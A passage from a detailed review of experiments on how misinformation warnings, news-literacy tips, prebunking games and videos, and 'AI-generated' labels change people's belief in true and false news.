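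Two further results count against the idea that these messages make people cynical. Most of the messages did not change participants' trust in journalists, scientists, fact-checkers, traditional media, university professors, social media or the government. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, every effect on belief, useful or harmful, had disappeared.

A temporary loss of belief in true claims can still matter because people see far more true claims than false ones. If 1% of the claims in a person's feed are false, then based on the American figures for the usual news report, the total loss of belief would be almost 90 times as large for true claims as for false ones. Such a news report would be worth publishing only if believing a falsehood did about 90 times as much harm as doubting a truth, or if the report had other benefits. This calculation applies only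 to the few days that the effect lasts.

The paper originally declared no competing interests. The researchers later corrected this to include one author's commercial affiliation and funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, which they had previously mentioned only in the acknowledgements (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024, *Author Correction*). Readers should know about the funding because Meta has an interest in how people judge fact-checks and tips on its platforms, but the correction did not change any results.

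### A two-minute video about generative AI

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested a message specifically about AI. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch one of two videos or none. The first video, just over two minutes long, showed how someone could use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news article and a realistic picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. The second showed the same tools producing art, namely a poem about a car made of potatoes and a matching image. Neither video explained how to recognise AI-made content.

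Participants then saw eight news items, each with a headline and an image, and said whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine and four were false and made with AI. People who had watched the disinformation video were more likely to call an item fake than people who had watched no video (odds ratio 1.16). If the comparison group called about half of the items fake, that is a rise of just under four percentage points. The effect was about the same for genuine and false news.

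The evidence is fragile for the claim in the paper's subtitle that exposure to information about generative AI "decreases believability of news". Tulin and colleagues calculated a response threshold (c) for each person, which averaged −0.07 without a video, −0.19 after the art video and −0.22 after the disinformation video. The averages suggest more doubt after the videos, but the groups did not differ significantly (p = .12).

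The two analyses disagree partly because they handle repeated answers from the same person differently. The odds ratio comes from a model that treats roughly 7,200 answers as independent, although each person gave eight of them. Someone who suspects one item will often suspect the next, so eight answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of eight people, and treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. The comparison of thresholds avoids this problem by using one value per person, but it tests all three groups at once and could miss a difference between two of them. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference in c of 0.15 between the disinformation group and the group without a video, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.3. The video may well have made people somewhat more ready to doubt, but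 chance could also explain the difference.

Discrimination (d′) did not differ significantly between groups either (p = .73). It averaged 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video. The paper gives 0.52 for the art group, but this must be a misprint, probably for a value near 0.2, because the confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.38. People in all groups could barely tell the items apart. The overall average d′ of 0.15 corresponds to an AUC of about 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The items were deliberately difficult, since Tulin and colleagues had tested 19 beforehand and avoided those that nearly everyone got right or wrong.

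It is also unclear what in the video caused any extra doubt. The art group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so the experiment cannot show whether people reacted to the threat of disinformation or only to learning what the tools can do. The comparison group watched no video and skipped the question that followed each one, which asked viewers what they thought of it and may have made them more wary.

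Most viewers of the disinformation video answered that question by saying they felt scared and didn't know "what to believe anymore". Minutes later, the same people judged the news almost as the comparison group did, even though their answers had sounded like the beginning of cynicism. What people write about their trust just after an alarming video is therefore a poor guide to how much they will believe.

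Tulin and colleagues also found that people not already familiar with generative AI were more likely to call items fake (odds ratio 1.33), a difference larger than the effect of the video. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who had heard of deepfakes were more suspicious than those who had not. Both results are correlations, but Tulin and colleagues' Canadian result does not fit the view that people who know more about AI doubt more.

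### Doubt about true news without a warning

Across the three groups, Tulin's participants judged an average of 46% of the items genuine, when half of them were. Research on news often finds a similar lean towards disbelief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 papers in which people rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. The studies covered 194,438 people in 40 countries. In 298 of the 303 results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, and the average gap was large, at 1.12 standard deviations.

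Pfänder and Altay then compared people's errors in rating true and false news. They measured how far the average rating was from the top of the scale for true news and from the bottom for false news. With all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36, so the errors were 0.40 and 0.36. Across the studies, the error for true news was larger by 0.32 standard deviations. They conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news.

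The size of this lean towards scepticism depends on the rating scale. It was 0.51 standard deviations in studies with a four-point scale, 0.22 in studies with a yes-or-no question, and almost zero in studies with a seven-point scale. Pfänder and Altay found these differences hard to interpret. Because the size varies with the scale, it is risky to describe the public as too sceptical by some fixed amount. The experiments also contain far more false news than most people's feeds do, so some of the doubt may be a sensible response to what participants were shown.

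Politics had a clearer effect. People leaned towards disbelief by 0.58 standard deviations when news was unwelcome to their political side, but showed no significant lean when it was welcome. They separated true from false about equally well in both cases. None of the experiments in this section shows whether general warnings about fakes make this myside bias worse.

### Telling people that most news is reliable

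If people doubt true news too much, a message might help by stating how rare misinformation is or by teaching people to recognise good reporting. The revised news report in Hoes's experiment tried the first approach and still lowered belief in true claims, but it stated only that misinformation was not widespread and gave no figure. Hoes and colleagues suggest that a number might work better, since people who hear that misinformation is "limited" may still imagine a lot of it.

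Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, compared ordinary warnings with ones that also emphasized how abundant honest information is. Neither kind had an overall effect on how well their 1,105 American participants told true information from false. The effects depended on how much people already trusted the media, so Hameleers and van der Meer suggest matching the message to the audience's level of trust. That would be difficult for a government or newspaper addressing everyone at once, though a platform could try it.

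The second approach has better support. Van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions*, gave about 3,600 people in the Netherlands and Belgium one of three sets of tips or none. One set explained how to recognise fake news, another how to recognise reliable news, and the third mixed the two. All three covered an article's purpose, sources, date, language and pictures. Participants then read a true article about pesticides from the Dutch public broadcaster's website and an invented one claiming that genetically modified food causes cancer. They rated the accuracy of each on a seven-point scale.

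| Change compared with no tips | False article | True article |
|---|---|---|
| Tips on fake news | −0.28 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Tips on reliable news | −0.15 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Mixed tips | −0.22 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The mixed tips look best. They reduced belief in the false article about as much as the tips on fake news did, and readers who saw them rated the true article significantly higher than readers who saw the tips on fake news did. According to the paper's abstract, mixed tips raise belief in accurate news, but this is true only in comparison with the tips on fake news. Readers who saw no tips rated the true article about as highly as those who saw the mixed tips.

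Van Erkel and colleagues also varied the false article to see whether people used the advice. Some versions attributed the cancer claim to a respected national research institute, and others cited no source. Without tips, the source made no difference. People who had read tips rated the article 3.70 when it cited the institute and 3.45 when it did not. A general increase in doubt would not explain this difference, so they had evidently learned to look for sources, though this was clear only in Belgium. But the tips did not detectably lower belief in the version that falsely cited the institute, so people who read them could still be fooled by a well-chosen fake source, which AI makes very easy to invent.

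The study used only one true and one false article, so it cannot measure how well people tell true news from false in general. The true article was neutral and well sourced, while the false one attacked the food industry. Readers might have trusted genuine news less if it had an emotional headline or an unnamed source.

Other studies of tips have given mixed results. *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust in traditional media* (Altay, De Angelis and Hoes, 2024) reports the benefits named in its title, and Tulin and colleagues cite it when they recommend that warnings emphasise how much trustworthy news is available. In *Brief and Effective*, Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026) found that tips helped a representative sample of Slovak adults discern fake news about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. However, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases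 Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News Among U.S. Adults* found that tips like Facebook's made Americans doubt accurate cancer stories as well as inaccurate ones.

Many of these studies report only discernment, which can improve when people merely become more doubtful. Pfänder and Altay have begun to reanalyse the original data from such experiments with signal detection theory. In slides from June 2025 titled *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they reported that it was not yet clear whether the interventions improve discrimination or only increase scepticism.

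### Readers who trust less but read more

People who become cynical about news should want less of it. A field experiment at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung tested whether trustworthy outlets could instead gain readers when fakes become hard to spot. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report inviting readers to take a short quiz in February and March 2025, which 17,199 did. Half tried to identify AI-generated images in three pairs of pictures. The others saw similar pictures and named the countries where they were taken. The AI quiz was much harder, with 28% of answers correct, compared with 88% on the country quiz.

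Readers who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation. They also trusted every outlet and platform in the survey slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Campante and colleagues estimated a small average drop, of 0.1 standard deviations in a 2025 working paper and about 0.05 in the 2026 results. Trust in the newspaper fell by only 0.02 points, from an average of 2.91 on a scale that ends at 3.

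Yet over the next three days, these readers made 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper's website than readers who had taken the other quiz. The difference was no longer significant after the fifth day. After five months, the AI group was also about one percentage point more likely to still subscribe, as roughly a third fewer people had cancelled. Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple economic model. When fakes make all news less dependable, readers trust even a good newspaper a little less, but it becomes more valuable to them because the alternatives have declined more.

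The effect may have come from failing a difficult quiz or from curiosity about AI. These probably do not explain all of it, because Campante and colleagues found no increase in clicks on articles about AI, and readers who found the geography quiz hard behaved much like those who found it easy. A greater problem is that about 94% of participants were subscribers, and the extra visits came mainly from heavy readers, with almost no change among light ones. People without a trusted newspaper might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news.

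News reports about misinformation can also shift trust from one source to another. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, analysed more than 800 American articles on the subject and found that most blamed social media. In her experiments, making such coverage more prominent lowered trust in news on social media, raised trust in print news and did not affect political trust. An exploratory study suggested that the coverage had these effects on trust in news because it reminded people of professional standards such as checking facts and relying on credible sources.

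The German quiz lowered trust in newspapers too, perhaps because it taught a different lesson. It showed readers that they could not tell real pictures from fakes, a problem that applies to newspapers as much as to Instagram, and it did not blame a particular source. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's readers also trusted it almost as much as the scale allowed, so their trust could hardly have risen. If print news is more reliable than news on social media, the shift in Thorson's experiments brought people's trust closer to how reliable each source is. Her experiments did not test whether people became better at judging individual stories.

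These findings fit a small, brief increase in people's readiness to doubt better than they fit cynicism. Belief recovered within a week in Hoes's American sample, and trust in institutions barely changed. A smaller survey by Campante and colleagues in February 2026, with a different sample, found no lasting effect on concern or trust. The evidence for a shift in the threshold for doubt is incomplete, because only Tulin and colleagues calculated one, and it was not statistically significant.

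All of these experiments exposed participants to a message only once, whereas people normally encounter such messages repeatedly. Tulin and colleagues and van Erkel and colleagues both suspect that repetition could have effects that a single exposure does not. Even if each message wears off within days, regular news coverage might keep doubt permanently somewhat higher. The experiments cannot detect this by comparing groups, because the comparison groups have been living with the same coverage.

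## Prebunking games and videos: the dispute over what they teach

Prebunking games and videos go beyond warnings and lists of tips by giving people a small dose of misinformation. They draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccination. Someone who meets a weak version of an argument together with its refutation should find it easier to resist a stronger version later. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) say in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that an inoculation needs a forewarning that someone may try to manipulate you, and a weakened example of the falsehood or technique with an explanation of how to recognise and refute it.

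Most newer inoculations teach people about manipulation techniques, in the hope that they will recognise these techniques in falsehoods they have never seen. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people. Supporters and critics agree that people usually rate false headlines as less reliable after an inoculation, but disagree about whether those people have learned to recognise falsehoods or have only become more doubtful.

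### What players and viewers do

The best-known inoculation is Bad News, a free browser game that people have played more than a million times. The player plays a "fake news tycoon" who sets up a news site and tries to attract followers. At each step, the player chooses between several posts or actions and watches two meters, one for followers and one for credibility. The game ends if credibility falls to zero. The player earns a badge for using each of six techniques: impersonating people, stirring up emotion, polarising audiences, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19, works in much the same way but covers only fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

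An inoculation video requires less of people. Van der Linden and colleagues tested one that lasts 19 seconds. It warns viewers about emotional manipulation on social media and shows an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as a harmless example.

In the usual test, people rate how reliable headlines or tweets are, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very), then play the game and rate them again. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) compared people who played Bad News with people who played Tetris. Ratings of 18 false headlines fell further after Bad News than after Tetris, and the paper concludes that the game made people better at spotting misinformation. Participants also rated three true headlines, but the paper does not report those ratings, so the players may have come to doubt headlines in general.

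In other studies, participants judge how manipulative a post is. This differs from judging whether it is true, since a true report can play on readers' fears and not all false ones do.

### The 2023 reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the data from five papers on the two games, including the ratings of true items that Basol and colleagues had left out. They used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which show how often people accept true and false items at every possible cut-off on the rating scale. The area under an ROC curve is called the AUC. They measured general doubt separately, on a scale from −1 (rating everything as true) to +1 (rating everything as false).

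The table gives some of their results. The two sets of headlines come from one experiment, in which different people rated each set before and after the game.

| | AUC before | AUC after | Doubt before | Doubt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, survey inside the game (13,564 people) | 88% | 91% | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, Basol's experiment (96) | 73% | 75% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris, Basol's experiment (102) | 70% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.07 |
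| Bad News, headline set A (480) | 75% | 78% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Bad News, headline set B (480) | 83% | 84% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Go Viral!, survey inside the game (1,771) | 89% | 90% | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In these samples, doubt rose significantly after Bad News and Go Viral!, except with headline set B. It did not rise significantly after Tetris. Discrimination rose significantly only in the two in-game surveys, by 0.17 standard deviations for Bad News and 0.06 for Go Viral!.

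Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the gain in the Bad News survey to its true headlines. There were only two, about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's exit from the European Union. Both stories had been widely reported, and players rated the headlines 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game. The false headlines were less familiar, such as one about a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*. If the game made players more doubtful of everything, the doubt could show only in headlines they were unsure about, all of which were false. Basol's true headlines were as obscure as the false ones, and belief in both fell. This is a good reason to disregard the survey's gain, though it doesn't prove that the players learned nothing.

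Combining all the samples, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that doubt rose by 0.57 standard deviations after the games and 0.16 after Tetris or no game, a significant difference (p = .012). Discrimination rose by 0.17 after the games and 0.09 without them, a difference that was not significant (p = .61). The evidence that the games increase doubt is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they don't improve discrimination. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the games' advantage in discrimination between about −0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations (95% confidence interval), so the title's "do not improve" is too strong. The games may well bring a modest gain that these samples were too small or too noisy to show.

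The extra doubt seems to fade. In one of the reanalysed experiments, players were more doubtful immediately after Bad News, but the difference was no longer detectable nine weeks later. In another, the doubt persisted for 13 weeks, but participants rated the same headlines five times, and by the end the Tetris group had become more doubtful too.

The same data can lead to different conclusions depending on the measure used. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden report in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) that Bad News significantly improved players' discernment in two large experiments, mainly because players believed misinformation less. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) list the ROC results for the same experiments in *Re-examining the bad news game*. In the first, with 1,216 people, discrimination rose by 0.02 standard deviations, which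 was not significant, while doubt rose by 0.37. Belief in false headlines can fall further than belief in true ones simply because people have become more doubtful, as happened after Warning B in the worked example.

### Two larger analyses with opposite answers

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos consistently improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news and did not make people more doubtful overall. The paper, which van der Linden co-wrote, uses signal detection theory, as the critics did. An earlier meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), had found that inoculation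 improved discernment, rather than discrimination, by 0.20 standard deviations.

The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* supports the critics. It combines individual answers from 30,530 people across 30 experiments in a network meta-analysis, which can compare many treatments even if no single experiment tested them all. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true from false information, but increased their readiness to judge information false. Prompts to think about accuracy changed neither.

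Paying people for correct answers was the only approach that helped them tell true from false without making them more doubtful. Payment doesn't teach anyone to recognise falsehoods, so participants apparently had some ability they were not using. If so, these tests partly measure effort, and an inoculation might raise scores for a while by making people try harder.

The preprint also reports that discrimination improved three to four weeks after an intervention. This is odd, because the skill ought to fade. Few experiments follow people for that long, so the result may reflect the particular experiments that did.

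### What could produce opposite answers

Of the two larger analyses, the one by Simchon and colleagues examined inoculation games and videos, whereas the preprint covers many kinds of prebunking, including writing letters to elders. This difference cannot fully explain their conflicting results, because the preprint reports no gain in discrimination for inoculation specifically, and Simchon and colleagues report a gain for both games and videos.

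In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a commentary on the dispute, Stafford praises Simchon's open data and preregistration but notes that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. Combining the experiments would not remove any flaw they share. Stafford suggests that the test items might carry clear but unrealistic signs of being false. This objection doesn't explain why Modirrousta-Galian and Higham got a different answer, since their data came from the same group.

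In many studies of prebunking games, the researchers wrote each false headline to display one of the techniques the game teaches, but took the true headlines from real news. Suppose that playing makes people reject an extra 20% of emotional headlines. If every false headline in the test is emotional and no true one is, players catch 20 percentage points more of the false headlines without rejecting any more of the true ones. In a feed where 40% of false stories and 30% of true ones are emotional, they would catch 8 points more of the false stories and wrongly reject 6 points more of the true ones. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarised way, and polarisation is one of the six techniques in the game Bad News. An experiment with headlines chosen this way can therefore show a real gain in discrimination that would mostly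 disappear in ordinary reading.

Most of the experiments also use very few true items. If a test has two true and six false headlines, each person's AUC is based on 12 comparisons, and one odd true headline affects half of them. This random variation makes a real improvement hard to detect. It can also make an improvement appear where there was none, if the true headlines in the second test happen to be easier than those in the first. When six of every seven items are false, as in Basol's test, people may also learn during the test that most items deserve doubt.

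Results also depend on how researchers turn ratings into judgements. They can use all seven points of the scale, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did, or split it in two, so that any rating above the midpoint counts as "true". Calculating d′ from a single split assumes that impressions of true and false items vary by the same amount. If impressions of true items instead vary 1.5 times as much, a group's d′ could rise from 1.25 to 1.5 just because readers became more doubtful, with no change in how the items seem to them. In other circumstances, the same false assumption would hide a real gain.

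### Tests by other researchers

New experiments by people outside the original group could help settle the dispute. Stafford cites experiments by Hoes and colleagues as independent support for the critics, but those tested fact-checks, tips and news reports, not inoculation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports a closer test, in which four teams of Canadian psychology students each repeated Basol's experiment with a larger number of true tweets. All four teams found that Bad News lowered belief in false tweets, but also lowered belief in true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount. Across all 353 participants, the game clearly increased doubt but did not detectably change how well people told true tweets from false ones (p = .70).

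The critics have also tried to repeat the most favourable result for Bad News. In a study of 1,002 people at Indian universities, discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, and the improvement remained when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data. But everyone had rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Average AUC was 73% before the game and 72% afterwards. This makes an effect of 0.45 very unlikely in their sample, but 150 people are too few to rule out a gain of 0.1. They also found no significant overall increase in doubt, so their experiment doesn't support the critics' claim that the game makes people more doubtful in general.

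They also dismiss a favourable study of 516 Swedish pupils, whose AUC rose from 87% to 91% after playing Bad News, because its effect size was only 0.06. That figure must be wrong or refer to some other measure. A difference of 0.06 standard deviations in 516 people would not be statistically significant, yet Seabrooke and colleagues report a p-value below .001. The real gain was probably about as large as that in the original Bad News survey. But the Swedish study had no comparison group, so the pupils might have improved without the game.

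Written inoculations gave almost no protection against climate disinformation in a large test by another group. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) gave 6,816 people one of six messages or none, then showed most of them 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. One message explained that almost all climate scientists agree on the human causes of climate change, and another asked people to judge information by its accuracy. The disinformation weakened belief in climate change and made people slightly worse at telling true climate statements from false ones. People only had to read these short texts, so the result is weak evidence about games, but it does show that the word "inoculation" covers messages with very different chances of success.

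### Telling players which answers were right

The game Bad News teaches people how misinformation works but gives them little practice in recognising reliable news. Leder and colleagues suspected this was why players sometimes became too doubtful, and tested a remedy in six experiments. Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who helped create the game, took part in this research, so they were responding to criticism of their own work.

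In the first experiment, 191 people rated a set of tweets and then played Bad News. Everyone then rated new headlines, but only half received feedback. After rating a headline and choosing which of the six techniques they thought it used, these players learned whether it was real and whether they had been right. A week later, everyone rated the original tweets again. People who had received feedback were more accurate about both misinformation and real news. They could not have remembered the answers, because the feedback had been about other headlines. A second experiment with 321 people tested several kinds of feedback and also found an improvement.

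The other four experiments took place inside Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. Leder and colleagues could not randomly assign players to receive feedback, so they compared people who played with feedback to people who played without it at a different time. Feedback improved discernment mainly by making players better at recognising real news.

Seabrooke and colleagues list the ROC results for the three Bad News experiments. The table shows the changes from before the game to after it, in standard deviations.

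| | Discrimination | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4, game only | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.35 |
| Experiment 4, game with feedback | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| Experiment 5, game with feedback | +0.06 (not significant) | 0.00 |
| Experiment 6, game with feedback | +0.19 | −0.10 |

Leder and colleagues write that feedback eliminated undue scepticism and even reversed it. That fits experiments 5 and 6, but in experiment 4 players given feedback still became more doubtful, though only about half as much as those who played without it. Seabrooke and colleagues call the gains in discrimination negligible. That is fair for the gain of 0.06 but less so for the gain of 0.19, which is about the size of the benefit Lu and colleagues found for inoculation in general. Feedback evidently does more to prevent extra doubt than to sharpen judgement. A pooled analysis that includes games with feedback will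 therefore look more favourable than one limited to the original versions.

The network meta-analysis found no significant effect of feedback on discrimination or doubt. It may have combined very different kinds of feedback. People learn less from a bare score at the end of a test than from an explanation of each answer.

Seabrooke and colleagues would replace the explicit rules with inductive learning, in which people practise on many examples, learn the correct answer each time and work out the differences. They argue that people already judge headlines better than chance while believing that they are guessing, so rules may not capture what people know. Higham's group found that this kind of practice markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. A benefit has been harder to show with news headlines. In an experiment by the same researchers with 282 Americans,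 neither Bad News nor inductive learning did detectably better than no training.

### Short videos and a field test on Instagram

Videos reach far more people than games, which players have to choose and finish. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), 1,583 people in the UK watched either an inoculation video about polarisation, conspiracy theories or fake experts, or a control video about freezer burn. They then rated how manipulative a series of social media posts were. Each inoculation video made people rate posts that used its technique as more manipulative, and none detectably changed ratings of harmless posts. Yet only the polarisation video significantly improved discernment, the gap between the two ratings. The other two may have improved it by an amount too small to detect, or their viewers may have also become slightly more suspicious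 of harmless posts.

A second study, with 1,603 people, tested videos about three faulty ways of arguing. Only the video about straw men, or attacking a distorted version of an opponent's view, improved discernment. A video about moving the goalposts, or demanding different evidence after someone has provided what was asked for, apparently made people more distrustful of sound arguments too. Videos made by the same team in the same format can therefore have different effects, and an average across many of them is weak evidence of whether a particular one is safe to show to millions.

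Van der Linden and colleagues ran the 19-second video as an Instagram advertisement aimed at 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, users could answer a two-option poll about one invented headline. The correct answer was emotional manipulation, which 59.6% of people who had seen the video chose, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%. The advertisement was cheap, at $8.25 per thousand impressions.

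A gap of 21 percentage points is large for such a short video. In an earlier field test on YouTube, similar videos raised correct answers by about 5 to 10 points. Much of the Instagram gap may come from who answered the poll. Instagram did not allow full random assignment, and only people who had watched at least half of the video counted as treated, which favours attentive users. The researchers had to target 45,285 people who had seen the video and 188,137 in the control group to get 403 answers from each, so people in the video group were about four times as likely to respond. The paper describes the bias from people choosing whether to answer as symmetrical between the groups, but the difference in response rates suggests it was not.

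Even a perfectly randomised version would not have answered the main question, because the poll contained no genuine or harmless headline. Someone who had learned to answer "emotional manipulation" to every headline would have scored full marks. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a technique is only a first step, and rely on Simchon's meta-analysis for the claim that inoculation does not make people too sceptical of credible news. The field test shows that a prebunking advertisement can reach a large audience cheaply and that some viewers may remember its lesson.

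### Prebunking against political deepfakes

Researchers have begun to use inoculation against deepfakes. In an article in The Conway Daily Sun, Bingbing Zhang of the University of Iowa describes an experiment in which one group read text messages about the threat of deepfakes and their typical features, another played a game in which they had to identify deepfakes, and a third received no inoculation. Participants then watched a deepfake of either Joe Biden speaking in favour of abortion rights or Donald Trump speaking against them.

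Both the messages and the game made people find the deepfakes less credible and increased their interest in learning about them, though Zhang and colleagues had expected the game to work better because taking part should teach more than reading. Zhang gives no figures for the size of these effects and says it is unclear how long they last.

The article describes the result as an improvement in people's ability to spot deepfakes, but every participant in the experiment watched a deepfake. The general warning that Ternovski and colleagues tested would have passed the same test. They could tell that it also raised suspicion of genuine footage only because one group watched the original video. Zhang's messages and game offered more help than that warning, because they covered the features of deepfakes or gave people practice in finding them. They may have taught people to tell fakes from real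 footage, but only an experiment that included genuine clips of Biden and Trump could show this. Some of those clips should contain surprising statements, because viewers can accept a politician's familiar views as genuine without examining the video.

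## Labels that say content was made with AI

A warning label appears on the content itself, so viewers don't have to remember an earlier lesson or work out where it applies, as they do with prebunking. Meta, Google and TikTok have announced labels for AI-made media, and laws in California and the European Union require some kinds of disclosure.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels about how content was made from labels about whether it could mislead. Software can add a label about origin to everything an AI system produces, without anyone judging whether the content is true. A label about accuracy requires somebody to check each item, which is slow and often leads to disputes. Many government and company proposals therefore concern origin, although people worry mostly about deception.

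A label saying that content was made with AI is a stronger reason to doubt some kinds of content than others. A realistic picture of an arrest is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene, so someone who learns that software generated the picture should stop treating it as evidence, even though the arrest may have happened. A written summary of a court ruling can be accurate whether a person or an AI wrote it. Readers who take "made with AI" as a sign of falsehood will be right about many realistic pictures but will also doubt accurate text.

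In signal detection terms, an origin label makes readers more suspicious of every labelled item, true or false. This improves their judgement across a whole feed only if AI-made items are false more often than the rest. The label cannot help them tell an accurate AI-written article from an inaccurate one.

### Misleading images with and without a label

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in total in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the original post, and others saw it with a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, "like" it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

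The first experiment compared labels modelled on wording that platforms and policymakers already used. The "AI-Generated" label, which described "media that was generated using artificial intelligence", lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. A "Manipulated" label, for media that someone had "altered, manipulated, or fabricated", lowered it by 0.27, which was significantly more. A "False" label that mentioned independent fact-checkers lowered it by 0.23, which was not significantly different from the "AI-Generated" label.

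The second experiment combined statements about origin with a statement about accuracy. The table shows the change in belief compared with no label, in standard deviations. The figures for single-statement labels are rough calculations from the averages that Wittenberg and colleagues published.

| | No statement about accuracy | "Could mislead people" |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about origin | – | −0.21 |
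| "Edited or digitally altered" | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| "Generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.23 | −0.34 |

The words "generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief about as much as an explicit statement that the image could mislead. On average, participants said that every label had at least somewhat helped them understand whether the content was true. They evidently drew conclusions about truth from a label that mentioned only origin, and for these images those conclusions were correct.

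The "AI-Generated" label had much less effect on what people intended to do. Willingness to share fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither drop was statistically significant. The pooled estimate is a drop of about 0.06 (95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.14 to a rise of 0.02), so a small effect remains possible. In the first experiment, all the other labels reduced sharing, "liking" and interest in finding out more. In the second, most labels had weaker effects on these intentions.

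People share posts for many reasons besides believing them, and an absurd picture may be just as entertaining with a label. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that a weak effect on sharing may even be desirable if the label is meant to inform viewers without discouraging harmless creative work. But a platform that wants to slow the spread of a fabricated picture needs stronger wording or another measure, such as showing the post to fewer people.

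Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the results cannot show whether the labels would also make people doubt accurate pictures. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for research on AI-made content that does not mislead. They also disclose that Wittenberg later took a job at Meta and that two co-authors had previously received research funding, one from Google and the other from both Google and Meta.

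### The same label on accurate news

*News from generative artificial intelligence is believed less* (Longoni, Pennycook and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 4,034 Americans rated headlines by AI as less accurate than headlines by humans, even though AI has no career or political ambitions and might therefore seem more neutral. People were more likely to reject AI headlines whether they were false or true. Warning B in the worked example likewise produced both more hits and more false alarms.

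In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) separated the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. They showed 4,976 participants in the United States and the UK true and false headlines, some written by humans and some by AI. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy and participants' willingness to share it in all cases, even when the headline was true and written by a human.

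An "AI-generated" label had only a third of the effect of a "False" label, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*, so participants did not simply treat the two as synonyms. In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave people definitions of "AI-generated" that ranged from light assistance to full automation. They concluded that the label causes doubt because readers assume AI wrote the whole article without human supervision. That assumption is often wrong in newsrooms, where a journalist may have used AI only to polish a text.

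The drop in willingness to share headlines differs from what Wittenberg and colleagues found with images. People may share headlines mainly to inform others and striking pictures partly for fun, so doubts about accuracy might matter more for headlines. Neither pair of experiments tested this explanation.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) examines whether the doubt spreads beyond the labelled item. In mid-2024, the researchers surveyed 3,861 people from a panel recruited by random sampling of British addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels used in most such research. All participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated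 by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small "AI" icon.

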